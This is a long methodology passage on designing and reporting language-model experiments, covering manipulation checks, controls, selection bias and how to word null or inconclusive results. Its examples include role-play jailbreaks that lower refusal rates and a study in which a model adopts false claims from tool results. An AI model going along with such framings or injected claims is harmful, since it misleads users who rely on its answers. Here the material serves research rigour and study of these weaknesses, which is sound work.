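| Removing a direction | The projection onto it stays near zero in later layers too |
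| Adding text to the conversation | The model can repeat the text and identify who wrote it |

A steering experiment needs random directions for comparison because adding any long vector disturbs the model. If the chosen direction were no different from 19 random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only 5% of the time. A single random direction is a weak control because a meaningless direction would beat it half the time.

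Steering can also damage the text. If it garbles 25% of the responses and the judge labels 60% of garbled text as refusals, the measured refusal rate will rise by about 15 points even if the model never actually refuses. The plan could require at least 95% of steered responses to be coherent, as rated by someone who doesn't know which condition each response came from.

The baseline rate must also leave room for the change the experiment is meant to detect. If a model refuses only 4% of the plain requests, a jailbreak cannot lower its refusal rate by 10 percentage points. This is a floor effect, and the same problem near 100% is a ceiling effect. Dhuri's study had a floor effect because its coding agents introduced no confirmed bugs for the rules file to prevent.

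An effect on a rate can shrink well before the rate reaches 0% or 100%. An intervention that raises the log-odds of refusal by 1 would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. A researcher can use a pilot to find requests with a baseline refusal rate between, say, 20% and 80%, and the plan can require the baseline rate in the main run to stay in that range.

### A threshold for the manipulation check

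A manipulation can work and still be too weak to test the hypothesis. Suppose a system prompt describing cooking as dangerous adds 50 percentage points to the share of requests the model judges harmful in a pilot, and 25 points to the refusal rate. If the two rise in proportion, a 10-point rise in refusals requires a 20-point rise in harmful judgements, so the check should require at least that much.

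Many researchers instead ask whether the change was statistically significant. If the model changes its judgement on five of 20 requests, all in the intended direction, the rise is 25 points but McNemar's test gives p = .06. The 90% interval is roughly 9 to 41 points, so the manipulation may well have been strong enough. With 2,000 requests, a 2-point rise could be highly significant, but we would expect it to raise refusals by only about 1 point.

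The check therefore passes if the whole interval lies above 20 points, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is unclear otherwise. The hypothesis counts as tested only if the check passes. After a failed check, the experiment needs a stronger manipulation; after an unclear one, it needs more requests. If steering truly raises harmful judgements by 40 points and only 2% of requests change the other way, about 45 requests give an 80% chance of passing.

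### False answers under the wrong label

A series of blog posts about GPT-3.5 shows what can happen when nobody checks the manipulation. *Research Report* tested whether a language model gives more false answers after it has already given some. Each prompt showed the model 0 to 10 simple questions with false answers, such as "apples are blue", and then asked a new question. The author combined these prompts with nine instructions and a version with no extra instruction, and preregistered the hypotheses and tests.

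The error rate exceeded 14% only when the instruction told the model to answer incorrectly. That instruction served as a positive control, showing that the model could give false answers and that the scoring could detect them. Under the other instructions, the earlier false answers could have raised the error rate by at most 14 points. The author suggested that models may return to the truth after making mistakes, but also suspected that something in the set-up kept the error rate low.

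The questions may have made the correct word too obvious, as in "Deserts are (dry/wet)", so *Study 1b Pre-registration* registered a new study with true-or-false statements. The error rate was even lower, below 8% except under the same instruction, and *Study 1b* confidently rejected the idea that the question format had hidden an effect.

*I was wrong, simulator theory is real* describes a bug in both studies. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant (the model itself). The code had labelled the earlier false answers as system messages. The hypothesis was about a model that had given false answers, but the conversation did not show this model giving any.

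The corrected *Research Report*, which used the right labels, found error rates above 60% under every instruction after ten false answers. Preregistering both studies, including a positive control and repeating the experiment with new prompts had not revealed the bug. The positive control didn't depend on the earlier answers, so it could not show whether the model had received them properly, and the repeat experiment had the same bug.

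The first study contained a warning sign: 333 of its 10,650 responses had the wrong format, compared with 12 after the correction. In one condition the share reached 18%, above the plan's 10% threshold for considering whether to exclude data. Reading the exact messages sent to the model, or asking it what it had answered to the previous question, would probably have exposed the bug.

### Positive and negative controls

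The instrument should detect an effect in a positive control, which contains a known one, but not in a negative control, which contains none. For an automated judge, the controls could be 50 responses that clearly comply and 50 that clearly do not. For a whole experiment, the positive control could be an instruction to refuse everything, and the negative control a harmless rewording of each request.

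If the positive control fails, a null result has no clear meaning, because the instrument might have missed a real effect. A failed negative control makes a positive result doubtful, because the instrument might have registered an effect that wasn't there. Both controls should therefore be validity gates.

If a control fails, the next step is to find the cause using pilot data, repair the instrument, freeze a new plan and test the controls again on new material. Shalev Merin did much of this after the probe test failed on a model that must already have computed the value. Repeating the control until it passes does not show that the instrument works, because an instrument with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time.

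In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed such a rule when it was inconvenient. They studied the automatic tests used to check whether an AI agent has fixed a software bug. Cutting the tests off from the internet stops agents from looking up solutions, but it might also make good fixes that need online files fail. They hypothesized that this would happen to at least 3% of accepted fixes.

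None of the 281 fixes in the first study failed, so the registered rule counted the hypothesis as not supported. But cutting the connection changed the test set-up for only 59 of them, and the two conditions were identical for the other 222. With no failures among 59 independent fixes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 4.95%, and Ding and colleagues say the result gives no assurance of safety. The plan required at least 200 usable fixes, but it should have set a minimum number of fixes that the manipulation could affect. Ruling out a 3% failure rate would have taken 99 fixes of that kind.

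They then ran a second preregistered study on 63 more tasks. As a positive control, each task's official solution had to pass three times under normal conditions. One official solution failed once because of an intermittent crash. The same crash occurred in the only two accepted fixes that failed without a connection. The team kept the task, did not repeat the run, and declared the study inconclusive. For future studies, they suggest running each official solution several times beforehand and using a registered rule to exclude unreliable tasks. The results would then apply only to tasks that pass this screen.

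A positive control should also resemble the cases the instrument will be used on. In a separate set of 11 tasks chosen as likely to cause trouble, Ding and colleagues supplied the tests with the files that the official solution needed. The official solution passed all 11, but 6 of 15 other accepted fixes failed because they needed different files. Similarly, a judge that recognises the textbook refusals in a control set may still miss refusals that the model gives in character.

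Comparisons between methods also need a working baseline. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways to sort a neural network's components into groups that work together. On 27 artificial cases with known groups, the Fisher method scored 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the baseline scored about 0. Mayner did not count this as a win for Fisher, because the baseline's AUROC for telling whether two components belonged together was 0.47, below the pass threshold of 0.60. On 20 published networks where the baseline worked, the baseline scored 0.99 and Fisher scored −0.01.

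### A test for unchosen options

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a language model represents options it does not choose. The model read a puzzle with two routes, A and B, and answered with the letter of the better one. A probe then used the activations from just before the answer to pick out the second state on the other route from six candidates. The probe scored only if it was right on both versions of a puzzle, so random guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

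Sion had already applied two useful gates. The first tested whether the model could solve the puzzles. Qwen3-4B chose correctly only 9 times out of 16, below the required 70%, and two larger models also failed. Gemma-4-31B passed, solving all 60 of the shortest puzzles in its main check. The second was an audit of the target. Sion had planned to look for the last state on the unchosen route, but in all 300 pilot puzzles this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without any information about the route. Sion changed the target before recording any activations.

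The registered test required the probe to beat four baselines on 293 pairs of new puzzles. The probe scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195, so the hypothesis failed.

The plan did not require the probe to pass a positive control. When Sion examined it afterwards, the probe could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen route, which the prompt stated outright. The main weakness seemed to be that the probe used a fixed representation of each candidate's label, taken out of context. The registered verdict stands, but it shows that this probe failed, not that Gemma lacks the information. If the plan had required the probe to pass the control first, the verdict would have been "not tested".

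Sion then represented each label by the model's activations where the label appeared in the puzzle. The new probe succeeded on about 69% of pairs, but this was no evidence for the hypothesis either. Only two states were possible at the second step, one on each route, so a probe that detected the chosen state could identify the other by elimination. A control that did this succeeded on 82% of pairs. Sion abandoned an already prepared plan to confirm the new result because no score on this task could distinguish the two explanations.

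A repaired design removed the shortcut. The unchosen route split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second version of each puzzle swapped which path led to the reward. The correct choice and the list of labels stayed the same. The changed text came after the labels that the probe used, so the activations at those labels were identical in both versions. A probe that relied only on the choice and the labels would give the same answer for both versions and be right on only one of them.

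The first decision rule for this design counted a pair as a success if the probe was right on both versions, and wrongly assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. That rate holds if the two guesses are independent, but a probe that always gives the two versions opposite answers, and assigns those answers at random, would be right on both 50% of the time. In simulations of such a probe, the rule gave a false positive every time.

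Sion found this error before recording the activations and changed the measure to accuracy on single puzzles, where guessing gives 50% in either case. The new test also treated each family of related puzzles as one unit. In 5,000 simulated datasets for each kind of guessing, it gave false positives 2.5% and 2.2% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%.

The design now included a positive control: the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen route from 12 candidates at least 80% of the time. In the first run it scored 40%. Its accuracy on the unchosen route was 47.9%, which Sion treated as inconclusive because the probe was not sensitive enough. Using a different layer raised the control score to 75%, and the score was still rising as the training data grew.

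Sion then added 3,000 puzzles and chose the layer by its score on the positive control rather than its score on the unchosen route. On new families of puzzles, the positive control reached 89%. A second control tested whether the probe could tell how the chosen route continued, and it also passed, with an accuracy of 0.756. Accuracy for the unchosen route was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = .18).

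This null result is far more informative than the first one, because the probe could decode similar information about the chosen route. It is still exploratory, since Sion never ran the repaired design on a sealed test set. The plan also didn't define the smallest effect of interest, so the result can't show that the effect is negligible. A probe that can decode the chosen route might still miss information about the other one. Accuracy was 0.703 when the changed text came before the labels, but in that order the labels' own activations could differ between the versions. Sion estimated that a sealed test with 600 families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, and decided not to run one.

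### Keeping only the trials that worked

Analysing only the prompts on which a manipulation worked can produce a spurious effect. Suppose that half of 100 requests are mildly harmful, with a projection of 1 onto the harm direction, and half are severe, with a projection of 3. A jailbreak leaves every projection unchanged but succeeds on 80% of the mild requests and 20% of the severe ones. The 50 successes have an average projection of 1.4, compared with 2 for all 100 requests without the jailbreak. A researcher comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak weakened the harm signal, when the average is lower only because the jailbreak worked better on mild requests.

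Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that random assignment makes the groups in an experiment alike on average, but selecting people by something measured after the treatment can make them different again. In their example, a school randomly assigns students to a civics course to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. If the researcher compares only students with little interest in politics afterwards, those who took the course are the ones who stayed uninterested despite it. They would probably have voted less anyway, so the course could seem to reduce voting. The bias can have any size and either direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove it.

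The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals and found that 35 selected cases or adjusted the analysis using variables the treatment might have affected. About a quarter of the 75 dropped or separated cases this way.

Dropping cases that fail a manipulation check can bias a comparison even when both conditions fail equally often. If one framing works only on the mild half of the requests and another only on the severe half, both fail 50% of the time, but comparing the remaining cases means comparing mild requests with severe ones. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove this in general. They also repeated a survey experiment on support for nuclear strikes whose original analysis had dropped people who misread the scenario. With everyone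 included, the evidence for the original study's main claim became stronger, so dropping people had hidden part of the effect.

Testing the same requests with and without the jailbreak helps. In the example above, the plain versions of the 50 successful requests also have an average projection of 1.4, so the false effect disappears. But pairing doesn't help if the jailbreak changes the projection by different amounts for different requests. Suppose it raises the projection by 1 unit for half of the requests and lowers it by 1 for the other half, and succeeds on 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. The average change is then zero over all requests but −0.4 among the successes.

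The safest plan is to analyse every prompt in its assigned condition, whether or not the manipulation worked. This estimates the average effect of trying the manipulation, which is smaller than its effect where it works but is free of selection bias. The plan should also define the outcome so that no response has to be dropped. If the outcome is harmful compliance, for example, a garbled response counts as non-compliant.

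Researchers can safely select prompts by a check made before the manipulation, such as whether the model refuses the plain request. But if responses are randomly sampled, they need new plain responses for the comparison. Suppose the model refuses each request 80% of the time, with or without the framing. If the researchers keep only the requests it refused in one plain run, the refusal rate in that run is 100% because of the selection. The framed rate is still 80%, so the framing appears to lower the refusal rate by 20 points. A second plain run would also give 80%, showing no change.

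Sometimes the question concerns only cases that pass the check. Aronow and colleagues show how to calculate the range of possible effects for cases that would pass in every condition. Suppose that steering raises the share of garbled responses from 10% to 20%, and that the refusal rate among coherent responses falls from 90% to 70%. Without further assumptions, the refusal rate could fall by anywhere from about 7 to 34 points among requests that would get a coherent response with or without steering, before allowing for sampling error. The range widens quickly as more responses fail the check.

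Experiments on models have an advantage over surveys because the researcher can run the same request in both conditions. If the model always gives the same response to the same input, the researcher can identify the requests that get coherent responses in both conditions and compare only those. The result then applies only to those requests. Similarly, Sion analysed only puzzles that the model had solved. This narrowed the conclusion but didn't favour the probe over the baselines, because all were tested on the same puzzles.

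### Strengthening the manipulation until an effect appears

If steering has no effect at first, the researcher may double its strength and try again. Someone who tests five strengths and stops at the first significant result has up to a 23% chance of a false positive if the tests are independent.

A large enough steering vector in almost any direction will disrupt the model, and refusals may then change for reasons unrelated to harmfulness. A researcher who keeps increasing the steering strength is therefore likely to find an effect, and testing more prompts would only make it look more certain.

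A researcher can reasonably strengthen a manipulation that has failed its check, as long as the decision does not depend on the primary outcome. In a pilot, the researcher could look for the lowest strength at which harmful judgements rise by at least 20 points and at least 95% of responses remain coherent. The researcher would then fix that strength in the plan for the main run, which would use new requests. If no strength meets both conditions, the experiment cannot test the hypothesis with this direction, and the researcher should report that instead of running it.

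If the researcher wants to study the effect of strength, the plan can include several strengths from the start. The researcher then reports the results at every strength, tests random directions of the same length at each one, and applies Holm's method if a success at any strength would count as support. A rise in refusals is not evidence for the hypothesis if it appears only at strengths where the random directions raise refusals just as much.

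## Reporting null, ambiguous and untested results

Many reports use "no effect" for negligible, inconclusive and untested results alike. Most readers will remember one sentence from the abstract, and if the researcher words it carelessly, they can't tell what the verdict was.

### One experiment with five possible outcomes

The following experiment is invented. A researcher wants to know whether a role-play jailbreak weakens a model's internal harm signal. The researcher sends 60 harmful requests to the model, each plain and framed, and measures the change in projection onto a harmfulness direction. The unit is the standard deviation of the 60 paired differences. The smallest effect of interest is 0.3, and the frozen plan assigns the first verdict that applies:

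1. Not tested, if the direction's split-half cosine is below 0.80 or the framing lowers refusals by less than 20 percentage points.
2. Supported, if the 95% interval for the change lies wholly below −0.3.
3. Negligible, if the 90% interval lies inside ±0.3.
4. Inconclusive, in every other case.

The 90% interval for "negligible" is the usual one for equivalence testing, and the 95% interval makes "supported" a little harder to reach. The standard error is 1/√60, or about 0.13. Here are five data sets that the experiment could produce:

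| Data set | Split-half cosine | Refusals out of 60, plain and framed | Change in projection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 54 and 30 | −0.62 (95% interval −0.88 to −0.36) | Supported |
| B | 0.85 | 54 and 30 | −0.05 (90% interval −0.27 to 0.17) | Negligible |
| C | 0.85 | 54 and 30 | −0.25 (95% interval −0.51 to 0.01) | Inconclusive |
| D | 0.85 | 54 and 52 | −0.05 (90% interval −0.27 to 0.17) | Not tested |
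| E | 0.41 | 54 and 30 | Not interpreted | Not tested |

The researcher could publish these sentences:

- A: "The framing lowered the projection onto this model's harmfulness direction by 0.62 standard deviations (95% interval 0.36 to 0.88), which is more than our smallest effect of interest, 0.3."
- B: "The framing lowered refusals from 54 to 30 out of 60, but any average change in the projection was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations (estimate −0.05, 90% interval −0.27 to 0.17)."
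- C: "We could not tell whether the framing lowers the projection by 0.3 standard deviations or more (estimate −0.25, 95% interval −0.51 to 0.01)."
- D: "The framing lowered refusals only from 54 to 52 out of 60, so we did not test whether a working jailbreak changes the projection."
- E: "Directions from two halves of our prompts had a cosine of only 0.41, so we did not interpret the projections."

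### The same numbers with different verdicts

Data sets B and D have the same estimate and interval. Someone who saw only the projections could not tell them apart, but only B is informative about how jailbreaks work.

Suppose that under one theory a working jailbreak lowers the projection by 0.6, and under another it leaves the projection unchanged. In B the jailbreak worked, and an estimate of −0.05 is about 8,000 times as probable under the second theory as under the first. In D the model refused almost every framed request, so the framing was not a working jailbreak and neither theory predicts a change. D's estimate is therefore equally probable under both theories, and testing 6,000 requests instead of 60 would not change that.

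B's estimate of −0.05 fits a theory that predicts a fall of 0.1 exactly as well as one that predicts no change, so the sentence for B gives a bound and doesn't claim that the change was zero.

Saying that "the model recognises harm just as well inside the framing" would over-read B, which shows only that any average change along this direction was too small to matter. The model may also represent harm along other directions, and the average hides variation between requests. With a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1, if the differences are roughly normal, the framing shifted about three-quarters of the requests by more than 0.3, up or down, but these shifts nearly cancelled in the average.

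For D, the correct conclusion is that this framing did not jailbreak this model. Writing "The harm signal survives the jailbreak" would over-read the result, though it is tempting because it would make a better paper and the projections seem to support it. The researcher can still report, as an exploratory result, that adding the text barely moved the average projection.

One hypothesis in Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3 went untested at one token position because the positive control failed there. The study measured the share of the refusal direction's length that lies within a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space built from three sets of moral texts. A low share would suggest that refusal has little to do with the model's moral representations. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured each moral direction against the space built from the other two. At the token just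 before the answer, these known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47. A typical random direction would score about 0.45 there, and 5% of random directions exceeded 0.557. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore be uninformative, and Reblitz-Richardson marks the position as invalid for this test.

### Claims that go beyond A, C and E

Even a clear positive result is easy to overinterpret. For A, a researcher might write, "The framing works by hiding the harm from the model." A correct version would be, "The framing lowered both the harm projection and the refusal rate, but we did not test whether one change caused the other." A steering experiment could test that.

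C could be misreported in either direction. One researcher might write "The framing did not weaken the harm signal" because the p-value is .058. Another might write "The framing weakened the harm signal, although the result narrowly missed significance". An accurate report would say that the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.51 to almost no change. The 90% interval for C runs from −0.47 to −0.03, which excludes zero, so a researcher who was free to choose the interval after seeing the data could have announced an effect, though perhaps one much smaller than 0.3.

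For E, "The model has no stable harmfulness direction" goes further than the result supports. The accurate statement is "Our prompts gave too noisy an estimate of the direction", because more prompts might well produce a stable estimate.

Suppose that the projections in E gave the same interval as in B, −0.27 to 0.17. Correcting for the shrinkage described earlier widens this to about −0.35 to 0.22, which extends outside the band. The same correction in B, where the cosine was 0.85, gives −0.28 to 0.18, and the verdict stands. (Both figures assume that requests vary about as much along the estimated direction as along the true one.)

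### Absence of evidence

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used the saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as the title of a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*. In the invented experiment, a test against zero is non-significant for both B and C, but only B provides evidence of absence, at least for changes of 0.3 or more.

*Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* argues that ambiguous null results have held back a whole field. Trials of short counselling sessions for drinkers often found no significant difference between groups, and the usual analysis could not show whether the sessions were ineffective or the trials uninformative. Researchers may waste years looking for an effect that does not exist if they treat a true null as unproven, or abandon something that works because they treat an inconclusive result as a null.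 A safety team that mistakes an inconclusive result for a null could drop a useful monitor or ignore a real weakness.

Statisticians have warned for decades against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, but the practice continues. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises an experiment on how fighting viruses burdens wild salmon. The experimenters had predicted three kinds of burden, found no significant differences, and rejected all three hypotheses. Their conclusion mattered outside the laboratory because people were already arguing about whether one of the viruses threatens salmon in the Pacific.

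Bayes factors can measure how strongly a null result supports the absence of an effect. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined all 207 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015, and 21.7% of them reported a null result for at least one primary outcome. It calculated Bayes factors for 43 of these results. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied greatly, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. Even in a journal that publishes large trials, then, results reported as "no significant difference" deserved very different amounts of confidence.

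### Why observed power adds nothing

A reviewer who reads "no significant effect" may ask how much power the experiment had. Many researchers answer with observed power, which is the chance of a significant result if the true effect were exactly as large as the observed one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is roughly

Φ(|z| − 1.96),

where z is the estimate divided by its standard error and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. (When z is close to zero, a second term for significance in the opposite direction adds up to 2.5 percentage points.) The p-value also depends only on z, so every p-value corresponds to one value of observed power. A result with p = .05 always has an observed power of about 50%.

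| Data set | p-value | Observed power | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | .70 | 7% | Negligible |
| C | .058 | 49% | Inconclusive |
| D | .70 | 7% | Not tested |

Observed power cannot separate B from D, and it ranks B and C in the wrong order. A reader who trusts null results with high observed power would believe C and dismiss B as underpowered, although B excludes an effect of 0.3 and C does not. This always happens with non-significant results, because higher observed power goes with a smaller p-value and so with more evidence against the null hypothesis. A result with p = .70 has an observed power of 7% whether the experiment used 60 requests or 6,000, although the interval would be ten times narrower with 6,000.

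*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) called the use of power calculations to interpret a completed experiment "fundamentally flawed" and documented how common the practice was. *COMMON MISTEAKS*, a University of Texas teaching page, adds that calculating power for the observed effect ignores which effects would matter in practice.

The problem with post-hoc power calculations is the effect size they use, not when they are done. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that earlier methodologists had warned against extending the criticism to every power analysis made after data collection. A researcher who forgot to calculate power beforehand can still legitimately ask how often the rule would detect a change of −0.6, provided that figure comes from theory or another experiment.

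A useful version gives the chance of every verdict. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning* did this for a Bayesian rule with 10,000 simulated experiments per setting. With 30 participants, a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations and a required Bayes factor of 6, the rule would find evidence for the effect 37.5% of the time, evidence against it 0.8% of the time, and ambiguous evidence 61.8% of the time. A verdict against the effect would therefore be surprising if the effect were real, while an ambiguous result would be normal. For the invented experiment, assuming that both gates pass, the chances are about:

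| True change | Supported | Negligible | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 0.1% | 49% | 51% |
| −0.3 | 2.5% | 5% | 93% |
| −0.6 | 63% | Under 0.1% | 37% |

Reporting the minimum detectable effect is a shorter alternative. This design has an 80% chance of distinguishing a true change of about 0.37 from zero, and an 80% chance of a "supported" verdict if the true change is about −0.67. These figures describe what the experiment could detect, but they leave out what it found. For example, B excludes changes of 0.3 or more, although 0.3 is below the minimum detectable effect. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a commentary on Hoenig and Heisey's paper, defends the detectable effect as a decent rough guide to the uncertainty of a non-significant result, but concludes that the confidence interval is a better one.

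An experiment can also clearly detect an effect smaller than its minimum detectable effect. Reblitz-Richardson planned an experiment on 100 harmful requests with a minimum detectable effect of 14 percentage points in OLMo-3's refusal rate. Removing a direction linked to moral judgments raised refusals by 12 points compared with removing random directions, with a 95% interval of 6 to 19. This still counts as a detected effect because the interval excludes zero. The 14-point figure describes how often an experiment of that size would detect an effect, and isn't a threshold for judging its results.

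The same reasoning applies if a reviewer objects to B because the design had only a 49% chance of a "negligible" verdict. That low chance was a good reason to test more requests, but it doesn't make the resulting interval less trustworthy. Bacchetti (2010) argues more generally in *Current Sample Size Conventions* that a focus on power neglects a completed study's most important results, its estimates and intervals.

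### No detections in 400 trials

In 2026, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey reported that some Claude models can notice when someone tampers with their activations. He added a vector for a concept to the residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a strict success only if the model stayed coherent and both noticed the injection and named the concept before its own output could reveal it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met this standard in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

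An independent researcher then tried the same test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, with two of Lindsey's concepts ("love" and "all caps"), five strengths and two versions of the prompt. The researcher ran 20 trials of each combination, 400 in all, and none was a strict success. The 80 control trials without an injection produced no false alarms.

For zero events in n trials, the rule of three gives a 95% interval from 0 to 3/n, as *Missing data as data* explains. Here that is 0 to 0.75%. But the 400 trials were not 400 independent tests of whether the model can introspect, and the bound depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to:

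| What counts as one observation | Observations with no success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A trial, averaged over all the settings | 400 | 0.75% |
| A trial at any one strength | 80 | 3.7% |
| A combination of concept, strength and prompt | 20 | 14% |
| A concept | 2 | 78% |

The second row is the fairest comparison with Lindsey's 20%, which came from the best setting, not an average over settings. A rate of 3.7% is still far below 20%, so the experiment excludes a success rate like Claude's for these two concepts at the strengths tested. The best strength might have fallen between those strengths, so the researcher also searched more finely around the point where the model's behaviour changed and tried three other layers, again without success.

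The last row concerns other concepts. Lindsey tested many, and a model could fail on two concepts and still detect most of the others. A follow-up with 40 concepts and 10 trials of each would have cost about the same and supported a much broader claim.

The result covers one model, run with 8-bit weights to save memory. One clear failure is enough to refute the claim that every large chat model can pass this test, if the test could detect success. The injection did reach the model, because at high strengths the model reliably named the injected concept, although the rest of its text was nonsense. It is less certain that the whole procedure would have recorded a success, because Claude's weights are private and nobody could run the same code on a model known to pass. The researcher also lists the reduced precision, the injection software and the choice of concepts as possible explanations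 for the failure.

The result supports the sentence "An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct never met the strict criterion for two concepts in 400 trials", but not "Open models cannot introspect." The researcher also suggests that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training, but holds this conclusion weakly. That caution seems right, since the models compared also differ in company, architecture, precision and probably size. Other researchers, using a less demanding measure, have reported signs of detection in open models, so the null result should not be extended to weaker forms of the ability.

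### One criterion met and one missed

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) describes two registered experiments whose results appeared to conflict. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of a named item or abstain. The conversation contained an unsupported claim about the code, and this claim was false in the trials that counted. Bronder measured how often the model adopted the false code when the claim arrived as a tool result, the output of software the model has called.

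The first registered experiment compared a tool result with a statement in one of the assistant's own earlier messages. The model adopted the false code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and in none of 24 with the assistant's statement (p = .0047), which met the criterion. The second experiment compared a tool result with a plain-text record in the same message, and the user announced both records in advance. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did. This did not meet the criterion, which required a higher rate for the tool result (p = 1 on the registered test).

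The first experiment supports a difference between two complete ways of presenting a claim, but the size of that difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 49 percentage points. In an exploratory run four days earlier, the rate for the tool result was 14 out of 24. Bronder compared the two runs afterwards with two reasonable tests, which gave p = .080 and p = .021, and reports both because neither was chosen in advance.

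The second experiment could not have met its criterion once the rate with plain text reached 100%, because the rate with the tool result could not be higher. Bronder had planned for rates of about 29% with the tool result and 10% with the text, which would have given 80% power. If the plan had required the text rate to be below a limit such as 80%, the verdict on whether tool results influence the model more than plain text would have been "not tested". The experiment did show that a tool result was not necessary to make the model adopt a false code, since plain text did so every time.

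The result also does not show that the two formats have equal influence. A 90% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 0 points, which extends beyond a band of ±10. The ceiling could also hide a difference that would appear in a harder task. Bronder says that this is not an equivalence result.

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 5 adopted more false codes from a tool result than from its own earlier statement, but in the second, which used a different set-up, an announced plain-text record was at least as effective. "Models trust tool results more than text" would overstate the first result, and "Tool results make no difference" would overstate the second. To prevent both misreadings, Bronder includes a table of the conclusions that each observation does and does not support. The second experiment supports the the claim that plain text was sufficient, but it does not show that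 the two are equivalent, that plain text is superior, or that tool results have no effect elsewhere. Any small experiment could include such a table, and writing one takes less time than correcting a reader's misunderstanding later.

Bronder also decided not to repeat the experiment, because another identical run would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish between the possible explanations. One possible explanation is that the model was simply following the prompt's instruction to inspect both records.

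### A cosine of 0.10 and a bar of 0.46

In the comparison of refusal with moral judgment in OLMo-3 described earlier, Reblitz-Richardson reports "no coupling detectable above" a cosine of 0.10, which was the observed value. This wording overstates the test's sensitivity. The 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41, and the registered rule added a margin of 0.05, so only a cosine above 0.46 would have counted as evidence of overlap.

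That wording implies that the test would have detected any cosine above 0.10, but the bar was 0.46, so a cosine of 0.20 or 0.40 would have led to the same verdict. The number after "detectable above" should be 0.46, because 0.10 is only the cosine that Reblitz-Richardson observed. The paper already defines the minimum detectable effect as the 95th percentile plus the margin, so the correction needs no new analysis.

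The results for the other models make the problem clearer:

| Model | Observed cosine | 95th percentile for random pairs | Bar with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The test on Llama was the least sensitive of the three because its threshold was the highest. Treating the observed cosine as the detection limit would make it look like the most sensitive. A better sentence for OLMo-3 would be: "The cosine was 0.10, which is unremarkable for unrelated directions at this token, and our test could not have distinguished any cosine below 0.46 from chance."

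A low cosine can still support an upper bound on the overlap if the researcher reports a confidence interval, such as the one Reblitz-Richardson gives for the precursor of the refusal direction. The interval shows how large the cosine could be, whereas the null distribution shows whether 0.10 is unusual for unrelated directions. If the interval for the refusal-judgment cosine ran from 0.07 to 0.13, the researcher could report that the overlap is almost certainly below 0.13. This would not show that the overlap is smaller than chance would produce.

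"Coupling" is also too broad a word for what a cosine measures, because two perpendicular directions can still influence each other through later layers. In the ablation experiment above, removing the judgment direction changed 12 of the 100 requests from accepted to refused and none the other way. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this means moral judgment feeds into refusal, but the result is a good reason to describe a cosine as "overlap" and keep "coupling" for causal tests.

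Another result in the paper shows how to report an inconclusive verdict more informatively than "the results were mixed". To see what refusal depends on in Qwen2.5, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 19 matched pairs of requests. The possible verdicts included dependence on a single harm signal and dependence on broader moral content, but the registered rule returned "indeterminate". The paper states that the data exclude dependence on a single harm signal, since only 0.6% of resampled datasets supported it. Dependence on broader moral content was the most common result, at 44%, but the paper states that it was not established.

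### A status for every analysis

Most papers label their main result carefully but leave readers to guess the status of everything else. Shalev Merin avoids this with an appendix that lists about 70 analyses, each with its status and outcome. Besides preregistered, exploratory and pilot analyses, the appendix distinguishes post hoc analyses for which Shalev Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it from those with no such rule.

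This distinction is a useful addition to the usual one between confirmatory and exploratory analyses. A rule written before a late analysis limits how the researcher can interpret the answer, but the question still came from earlier results.

The appendix also records failures that a summary would probably omit. One preregistered probe was unscorable because it scored only 40.8% on its sanity check, exactly the score from always guessing the most common digit. In another analysis, the frozen code applied an accuracy gate of 0.90 instead of the planned 0.50. According to the entry, Shalev Merin corrected this after the first run without changing the statistics. One analysis appears only in the appendix. Another entry keeps its original label, NOT-USED, but marks the test as weak.

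For the invented experiment with data set C, the table could look like this:

| Analysis | Status | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of layer 14 | Pilot, on 25 other requests | Largest gap between harmful and harmless prompts | None |
| Split-half cosine | Registered gate | 0.85 | Passed |
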